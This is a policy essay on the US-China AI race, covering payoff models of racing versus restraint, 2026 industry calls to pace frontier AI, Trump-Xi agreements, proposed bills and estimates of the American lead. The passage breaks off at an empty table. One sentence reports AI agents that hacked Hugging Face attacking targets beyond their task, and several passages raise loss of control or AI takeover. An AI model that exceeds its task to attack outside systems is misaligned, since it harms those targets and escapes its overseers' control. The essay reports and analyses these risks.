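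Suppose each country can either hold back on the most powerful AI or race to build it. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the United States. The numbers are the same for China with the roles reversed.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The United States races, and winning alone is a prize** | 5 | 2 |
| **The United States races, and winning alone is dangerous** | 3 | 2 |

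If winning alone is worth 5, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China can reason the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone doesn't help, because even a government that was sure its rival would hold back would gain by racing.

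Now suppose winning alone is worth only 3, because a country that rushes ahead may lose control of what it builds. The best choice is then to do whatever the other side does. Let *q* be the chance, in Washington's view, that China holds back. Holding back is worth 4*q* on average, while racing is worth

3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*.

Racing and holding back are equally good when *q* is two-thirds, so each side should hold back once it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If both sides think it less likely than that, both will race even though neither wants to. Expectations matter here as they did for the AI chip that succeeded only if people expected it to. A forecast that both sides will race will come true if both governments believe it.

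Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous winning is. Suppose winning is worth 5 if the winner keeps control of its AI and 0 if it doesn't. A 40% chance of losing control reduces the value to 5 × 0.6 = 3. Any chance above 20% brings it below 4, the value of mutual restraint, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the argument about whether America must race is therefore about this probability. But both governments have to take the danger seriously to avoid a race. If Beijing puts the chance at 40% and Washington puts it at 5%, Washington will race, and Beijing will race because it expects Washington to.

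People who think that any superintelligence built in a hurry would kill everyone would put 0 in every cell where either country races. For them, racing is never better than holding back, no matter how little they trust China.

### What verification can do

A country that can check on its rival will notice sooner if the rival starts to race, so it will lose less by having held back. Suppose this raises the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1. If winning alone is worth 3, holding back is now worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*, which equals the value of racing when *q* is one-half. Verification has reduced the trust each side needs from two-thirds to one-half.

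In the prisoner's dilemma this is not enough, since 5 is still more than 4 and 2 is more than 1. Verification must also take away the cheat's prize. Suppose inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to rejoin the race, so that both end up with 2. Cheating on a country that holds back is then worth

5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 5 − 3*d*,

which is less than 4 if *d* is above one-third. So inspectors can miss quite a lot and still make a promise worth keeping, provided that they catch cheats before the lead becomes decisive.

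Countries that expect to deal with each other for decades have another reason to keep their promises, because a country that cheats loses later cooperation. This helps sustain agreements on trade and fishing rights. It would help much less with an agreement on superintelligence if the winner of the race never again had to treat the loser as an equal.

Companies within one country are easier to restrain than the United States and China, because their government can fine them for racing and nobody can fine either country. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine worth more than 1 point makes racing alone worse than holding back together. If the fine is worth more than 2 points, holding back is best even for a company whose rivals race.

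### Cutting corners to win

Racing is usually a matter of degree, because developers can also compete by spending less time on safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a numerical level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, everybody suffers a disaster.

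A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by 0.2, and the leader chooses safety level *s*. The trailing team can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below *s*, so winning is worth almost *s* − 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The trailing team will therefore choose the lower safety level and win if *s* is above 0.2 ÷ *e*, so a leader who wants to stay ahead can be no safer than that.

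| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 100% | 0% |

The technology is the same in all these rows and the teams are equally skilled, so the difference in danger comes entirely from how much they mind losing to each other. A larger lead makes the leader safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

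Their most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. In one example, two teams are each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.5. The average chance of disaster is 42% if both teams know both capabilities, and zero if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. With enmity at 1, the figures are 67% and 50%. Teams that know they are almost equally capable will sacrifice nearly all their safety to get ahead, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to.

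This is compatible with the case for verification, which concerns a different kind of information. A company may be tempted to skip its tests if it knows that a rival is only two months behind, but it can run them more easily if it knows that the rival is running its own. The model cannot represent this second kind of information, because its teams choose their level of safety once and can neither make agreements nor watch each other.

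Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman modelled the rivalry between states in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They started from the usual motive for a race, the belief that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, they argued, a rival about to lose the race might start a war to stop the winner. The winner might also lose control of its AI, or the few people in command of the AI might overpower their own democracy. They concluded that the countries face a "trust dilemma", as in the example where winning alone is worth 3, and that cooperation is therefore achievable.

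The argument is strong against anyone who believes that superintelligence will decide everything but that racing for it is safe. It is weaker against a government that expects AI to bring a steady economic and military advantage, as better aircraft or computers did. Such a government could want to stay ahead without expecting a war or a takeover, and would again face the prisoner's dilemma.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to make racing unattractive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance, for example by hacking its data centres, and think fear of this could deter everyone from trying. Like inspections, sabotage reduces what a state can gain by racing alone, but it could also start the war it is meant to prevent, which inspections would not.

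### The companies ask to slow down

In 2026 people at the companies began to describe their own position in these terms. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter later reached 1,171 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The signatories feared that automating AI research could make progress too fast for anyone to control the results. But they wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

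The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask anybody to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge helps a lot if each company would hold back once it expected the others to, but it would help little in a prisoner's dilemma.

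On the weekend of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and called for AI models to improve more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

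His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

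Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. This is the easiest of the three, since a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. But it also makes the other two more plausible, because rivals have little reason to believe a promise of restraint that nobody can check.

Martin (2026) reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former Treasury official, thinks the companies see themselves as in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others will too. Investors also make it harder to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint. Sam Altman did say that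 OpenAI would delay its sale over safety concerns, a step that costs more than publishing an essay.

Agreement between competitors can also be illegal. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to collusion (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September).

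The subscribers' suspicion is plausible, because companies that agree to release fewer new models might do so for safety or to save the cost of competing. A law requiring every frontier company to slow down would remove most of the legal problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. It would also carry a penalty for breaking it, which a private promise lacks.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

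Only governments could take Amodei's third step, and the American and Chinese presidents met three times between May and November. The two sides distrusted each other from the start. Around the time of the May summit in Beijing, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Asia Times (2026) quoted Chinese state media as saying that Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

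China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that Chinese and US officials had discussed AI alongside trade as they prepared for the next summit. That week, many other governments called at the United Nations for stronger controls on AI. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) recounts that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

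Trump then hosted Xi Jinping in Washington for a three-day summit that ended on 25 September. They agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. Analysts cited in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the AI dialogue might matter more than anything the leaders agreed on trade.

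The United States and China did not agree to limit what either country may build, allow inspections or exchange restraint for chips. Holland and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*, listed AI among the major unresolved differences. The governments even described the dialogue in different terms. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". But the official Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

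Four days after the summit, the American companies adopted a voluntary version of Amodei's second step in the White House Accord. Besides promising audits, they agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, as Mascellino reported. The accord did not limit the rate of progress.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and Chinese governments to use their dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be more useful than a hotline, because it could eventually give each side a way to judge whether the other was being careful.

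Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies could rent.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He told CNBC that competition would not affect this agreement, and that American companies still had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On the same day, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

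### Amodei's November plan and Congress

In November, Amodei turned from voluntary promises to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government would be able to block dangerous training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", and wanted to keep American controls on chip exports.

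A fixed wait would slow progress most when progress is fastest. If a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days, adding a wait of 60 to 90 days to each cycle would slow its progress by 25% to 33%. If AI has shortened the cycle to 60 days, the same wait would slow progress by 50% to 60%. Companies could get around the rule by improving their models in many small steps that never count as "much stronger".

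Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate AI by 4 December. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
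| **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three bills is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for, but even if it passed that month, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think AI will probably replace the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows its development.

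### First step, pretext or failure?

The most hopeful reading of these events is that the United States and China have taken a first step towards agreement. The Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). There is also a precedent in the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. But both countries built many missiles in those nine years, and nine years is a long time in the development of AI.

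A hotline is only weak evidence that countries are willing to hold back, because countries that intend to race also want to avoid an accidental war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two governments have a 90% chance of setting up a hotline if they are heading for an agreement and a 70% chance if they will simply race. Someone who thought these two cases equally likely should raise the chance of an agreement only from 50% to 56% on learning of the hotline. Inspections of data centres would be much stronger evidence. If the corresponding chances were 30% and 2%, news of inspections would raise the chance of an agreement from 50% to 94%. The promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions is closer to the hotline as evidence, since neither president wants a machine to start a war.

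Chinese commentators mostly read the calls for a slowdown as an effort to preserve the American lead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Such critics could point to Amodei, who promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead and wanted tighter chip controls and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones.

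The commentators are right about that aim, but it doesn't make the danger a pretext. Amodei can fear both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese victory. The limits he proposes would also fall on American companies first, which would be an odd choice if the danger were only a pretext for holding back China.

Their complaint does point to a problem with the payoffs, which is that mutual restraint may not be worth the same to both sides. If it would leave China permanently in second place, Beijing might value it at 2.5 instead of 4. China would then prefer to race alone, which is worth 3, even if it were certain that the United States would hold back. Trust would not be enough to change that, so the United States would also have to offer something, such as chips or a share in the benefits of advanced AI.

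David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Established companies can often afford compliance costs that newcomers can't. For example, a cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion but 40% for one with $50 million. Anthropic would be well placed to benefit because, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, it was winning the race it wanted to slow.

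Sacks's charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Rules that apply only to frontier models wouldn't affect a small company that trains none, and a government that can block dangerous training would most likely use that power on the leading companies. Karpf also suspects Amodei's motives but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks regulation shapes what companies find profitable and that companies shouldn't write it. Sacks welcomed the White House Accord, under which the companies police themselves, and Basu reports that he praised them for "accepting responsibility".

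The most pessimistic view is that incentives will keep the race going whatever anyone says. Ma predicts that no company will really slow down, and Martin also thinks commercial pressure could make a slowdown unlikely. Between July and early December, nobody accepted a binding limit on the pace of frontier AI, despite a letter from more than a thousand insiders, agreement between rival chief executives and two summits. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this outcome, but four or five months is a short test. Even the ozone treaty took about two years after scientists discovered the damage over Antarctica.

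A company can sincerely believe in the danger and also hope to profit from the rules, so these readings overlap, but they still lead to different expectations.

| Reading | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **First step towards agreement** | The governments report incidents to each other, compare safety tests and start to discuss limits they can verify | One side hides a serious incident, or the dialogue lapses |
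| **Preserving the American lead** | Washington keeps tightening chip controls and rejects any limit that would help China catch up | Washington relaxes the controls in return for verified limits |
| **Regulatory capture** | Leading companies support rules that burden smaller rivals, and resist liability and government vetoes | They support a law that delays their own best models and spares newcomers |
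| **Incentives win** | The bills stall, and no company delays a finished model for long unless its rivals do | A leading company accepts an expensive delay alone, or governments agree on binding limits |

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the truce in their tariff dispute expires on 10 January 2027. Because trade is so urgent, it will be weak evidence for any of these readings if they say little about AI. If they set a date for American and Chinese experts to test each other's models, that would be much stronger evidence that the two governments are looking for a way to stop racing.

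## What changes when one bloc leads?

If China will not agree to slow down, the United States can still slow down alone for as long as it stays ahead. People usually measure its lead as the number of months between the best American and Chinese models. But the United States also leads in chips, data centres and perhaps the use of AI, and the size of its lead differs greatly from one area to another.

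### How far ahead is the United States?

**Chips.** China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than the Taiwanese company TSMC, and its chips perform worse. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. The United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for this part of the lead, so it belongs to the whole American bloc. But Chinese chips are already good enough to train a strong model. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 without any Nvidia hardware. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 the model was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

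RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI compute at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, October 2026) estimated 9 to 1. This doesn't prove that the lead has grown, because the two estimates may count compute differently, for example in whether a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts as Chinese. Spending plans suggest that the lead will last. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned $53 billion over three years.

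**Models.** Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Estimates for 2026 vary widely:

| Chinese model | Basis of comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Combined score from US government tests | About 8 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
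| Kimi K3 (July) | Hacking skills, tested by the American and British governments | About 6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Epoch Capabilities Index | About 6 |

The April estimate comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Kimi is made by the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) calculated K3's position on the two indexes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes the hacking tests. The October estimate comes from a comment on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), which noted that an American model had first passed K3.1 Pro's score exactly six months earlier.

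The data are worst for **use across the economy**. Microsoft estimated that about 28% of working-age people in the United States and 16% in China used generative AI in the second half of 2025. It extrapolated from its own usage data, which probably cover China poorly. The number of users is also a poor measure of how far companies have changed the way they work.

### Why do the estimates disagree?

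A model's ranking depends on which skills a test covers. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is very good at them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at building web pages. But on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, it was behind an American model released seven months earlier. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests and adjusts for their difficulty, so a developer gains less by doing well on a few easy ones.

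Some estimates measure the lead in scores instead of months. Futurism quotes a Stanford report that put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives that figure for June, from Bloomberg's analysts. In October, the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of about 3% the lowest on record. October's record low was higher than Stanford's March figure, so these estimates don't form a single trend.

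A small gap in scores can correspond to a gap of many months. Kimi K3 scored about 155.5 on Epoch's index, 3.4% below Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored about 161. Yet according to the article that calculated K3's position, Chinese developers would match Mythos between 8.6 and 11 months after its release.

That forecast estimates how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The table gives the number of months since the leader was at the follower's present level. If the leader has just made a big jump, the time to catch up will be longer than the lag in the table.

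These comparisons use release dates. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, so the real lead may be longer than the public one. For planning a pause, four to eight months seems a reasonable range, and the most recent estimate is six.

### Fewer decisions, with more riding on each

Gul describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. Somebody forecasting when AI will reach a new level can therefore focus on those three companies and the US government, which makes the forecast simpler but not necessarily more certain.

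Suppose each developer independently has a 20% chance of pausing for a year (an invented number). If one developer is more than a year ahead of everyone else, the frontier has a 20% chance of not advancing that year. If three developers are tied for the lead, all three must pause for the frontier not to advance, which has a 0.2³ = 0.8% chance of happening. A forecaster therefore has fewer people to study when there is a single leader, but is much more likely to be surprised by one of them.

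The three American companies are nearly level, which makes progress at the frontier look more secure than it is. One law or presidential order could stop all of them, so a forecaster who treats their decisions as independent will be overconfident.

Decisions in Washington also affect forecasts of Chinese progress. The American chip rules of November restrict Moonshot's overseas compute. If it loses all of that compute, the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

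It is harder to forecast *which* Chinese company will catch up. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and few people would have named a food-delivery company as a candidate. Gul thinks this variety makes China resilient, because one or two failures would not remove it from the frontier.

### How long could the leader pause?

Suppose the leader stops improving its models, and the follower would normally need *L* months to reach the leader's present level. A share *s* of the follower's progress is copied from the leader. If the leader produces nothing new to copy, the follower advances at only 1 − *s* of its usual pace. It therefore draws level after

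*L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months.

A bloc with a four-month lead can pause for four months if the follower copies nothing, and for eight if half of the follower's progress comes from copying.

| Share copied (illustrative) | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| A quarter | 5.3 | 8 | 10.7 |
| Half | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Three-quarters | 16 | 24 | 32 |

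Nobody has measured *s*. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that the gap during a slowdown matters more than the gap today. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and ones derived from the United States. They think distillation, where a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, deserves the most attention.

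There is good evidence that Chinese developers train on the output of American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents that show Chinese organisations doing this. The Business Times reports that Z.ai's next flagship model is late partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. This suggests that *s* is above zero, but we can't tell from the delay whether *s* is a tenth or a half. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says distillation can replace only part of the training process.

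We also shouldn't count everything American in *s*. Smuggled Nvidia chips keep working when American developers pause, but no one can distill the models those developers would have built.

The formula is generous to the leader in one respect, because it assumes that copying stops being useful on the first day. In fact the leader's existing models would still be better than the follower's. If the benefit of copying them fades steadily as the gap closes, the pause can last

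(*L* ÷ *s*) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a four-month lead and *s* of one-half, this gives about five and a half months instead of eight. To get the full eight, the leader would have to cut off copying of its existing models when the pause begins.

The formula also leaves out several things that could change the answer a lot:

- **The follower's own breakthroughs.** A better algorithm discovered in Beijing would shorten the pause.
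- **Theft.** A spy who steals the leader's best model ends the lead overnight. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it this way.
- **Faster research.** The follower's own AI may speed up its research during the pause.
- **Compute.** Tighter chip controls would slow the follower, and the leader could keep building data centres while it waits.
- **Secrecy.** The leader may not know it has been overtaken until the follower releases a model.

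A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. At half speed, it would lose its lead half as quickly, so a lead that allows an eight-month pause would also allow a sixteen-month slowdown. Either way, it gives up eight months of progress. A slowdown may be easier to sustain, since customers still get better models.

Parrack is more optimistic, because the compute lead would remain even if the lead in models disappeared. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. On these figures, the American company could match the Chinese company's pace with under a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and customers. This would fail if China pooled its companies' compute or American export controls broke down, two of the objections Parrack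 considers.

### Would a leader use the time?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that every month of lead matters for safety, because rivals in a tight race would abandon caution. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and evasion of the chip controls. It adds that such a lead would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety.

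A lead that long would take time to build. Suppose half of Chinese progress is copied and the United States stops all copying tomorrow. If American companies continue at full speed, the gap grows by half a month each month, so a six-month lead becomes twelve only after a year. Under this plan, the United States races now so that it has time to stop later. This is risky because developers could lose control of their AI before the lead is long enough.

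The leading bloc may also keep developing AI without pausing. The United States has led since 2023, by as much as 14 months on Epoch's index, and has never used that time for a national pause. AI seemed much less dangerous for most of that period, so this is only weak evidence about what the country would do now. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that America would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, as Qi reported. Somebody who opposes a pause today because China is close could later oppose one because a large lead is too valuable to give up.

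The early nuclear age offers a discouraging comparison. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed international control of atomic energy. It would not give up its own bombs until inspections were in place, and the Soviet Union refused. The American lead made it possible to offer restraint but didn't make the Soviet Union accept. Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from about 9 bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

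A very large lead could also frighten the follower. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might negotiate, but it might also spend more on AI or try to sabotage American data centres.

Much of this argument doesn't matter for short pauses. Even if the follower copies nothing, a one-month pause shortens the leader's lead by about a month. Abu Baker concludes that the United States could begin a slowdown without China, provided that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google coordinate. This is right for a month and probably for a single wait of 60 to 90 days, such as Amodei has proposed. But repeated waits could eliminate a six-month lead. Two waits of 90 days would do so if the follower copies nothing, and four would if half of its progress comes from copying.

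An individual American company has less room to slow down than the country as a whole. A company that pauses alone could fall behind a domestic rival within weeks, even if China trails by a long way.

### Copy, hedge or build

Copying is usually the cheapest way to respond to another country's lead, but it keeps the follower slightly behind, because the leader has to build something before the follower can copy it. McGuire thinks China has become more reliant on American technology as it tries to keep up, and cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. LongCat is evidence against this, since Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips. The two cases are compatible if China's own chips are good enough to train some strong models but too scarce to train all of them.

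Most countries cannot build every layer of AI themselves. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that states other than the United States and China can choose only between forms of "managed dependency". A government can hedge by using American models for some services and Chinese open-weight models for others. Späth calls the tendency of open models to catch up within months a "rubber band". It gives countries that could never have built such models access to nearly the best AI. By his account, a six-month lead matters greatly to the United States and China but much less to a country like Austria.

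If American companies succeed in preventing distillation, open-weight models will probably fall further behind. That would give the United States more time to pause, but it would also leave other countries with worse free models and more reason to build their own.

Whether it is worthwhile for a country to build its own AI depends on how likely it is to lose access to foreign AI. Suppose renting foreign AI costs a country $1 billion a year, running its own costs $3 billion, and being cut off would do $20 billion of damage. The extra $2 billion is worth paying if the chance of a cut-off is above 10% a year. A leader that uses its position to threaten other countries makes a cut-off seem more likely to them, which gives them a reason to become independent of it.

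### Does the inventor gain the most?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity, have shifted the balance of power mainly through how widely each country adopted them. Ding thinks people pay too much attention to who invents a technology first.

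In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry and was ahead of the United States in much of science. But American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, helped by schools that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and the United States became the leading economic power. In the 1980s, Japan overtook the United States in memory chips, and many people expected its economy to overtake America's too. But the United States put computers to use across more of its economy, and Japan never caught up.

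A country with worse AI could gain more from it if a larger share of its workers use it. Suppose AI makes each user 12% more productive in the leading country, where 20% of workers use it, and 10% more productive in the follower, where 40% do. Output per worker then rises by roughly 0.2 × 12% = 2.4% in the leader and 0.4 × 10% = 4% in the follower.

Recorded Future (2025), a security company, similarly concluded that diffusion will very likely decide the economic contest between the United States and China. JPMorganChase thinks the United States is betting on frontier capability, while China is betting on rapid adoption and cheap models that are good enough. However, China's focus on adoption does not mean it is succeeding. Ding himself argued in 2023 that China was much better at innovation than at spreading new technology, and Microsoft's estimates of AI use, which may be unreliable, also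 favour the United States.

Ding's history is a good reason not to equate a six-month lead in models with a lead in power. But it rests on a few cases that unfolded over decades, and AI may differ from electricity in ways that favour the inventor. Unlike electric motors, AI is already speeding up the research that improves it, so a small lead might grow before anyone else could make use of the older technology. AI can also do some of the work of installing itself, so a shortage of trained engineers would be less of an obstacle.

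Compute matters for spreading AI as well as developing it, because the chips that train a model can also run it. Parrack calculates that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China. Whether it gained nine times as much would depend on how many of its companies, hospitals and government offices had found useful work for them.

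## How do other powers shape AI through standards and infrastructure?

Few countries can match the computing power of the United States or China, but many can influence which AI systems people adopt and how hard those systems are to replace later. Once people have adopted a system, switching can become too costly, which economists call lock-in. An early law or cheap offer can therefore matter more than the quality of the technology.

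### How a dozen customers can decide a market

The economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) contains the best-known model of lock-in. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each chooses between two systems, A and B. Suppose half naturally prefer A by 5 points and half prefer B by the same amount. Each earlier adopter of a system also adds 0.5 points to its value, for instance because more people know how to use it or write software for it.

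Somebody who naturally prefers B will choose A anyway if

0.5 × (adopters of A − adopters of B) > 5,

which happens once A is more than ten adopters ahead. People who naturally prefer A were going to choose it in any case, so from then on everybody chooses A and its lead keeps growing. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than ten ahead.

Until then, A's lead goes up or down by one depending on who arrives next, like a running score of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that the lead is bound to pass one threshold or the other eventually. From an even start, this takes 121 buyers on average if buyers who see no difference stick with their natural favourite. A forecaster who knows everybody's tastes can be sure that one system will take over, but not which one.

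Now suppose B is the better system, worth 3 extra points to everybody. Buyers who lean towards A now prefer it by only 2 points, and they switch to B once it is more than 4 adopters ahead. Those who lean towards B prefer it by 8 points, and they switch only when A is more than 16 ahead. A can still win, and a few early customers help it a lot:

| A's head start | Chance that A takes over although B is better |
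|---|---|
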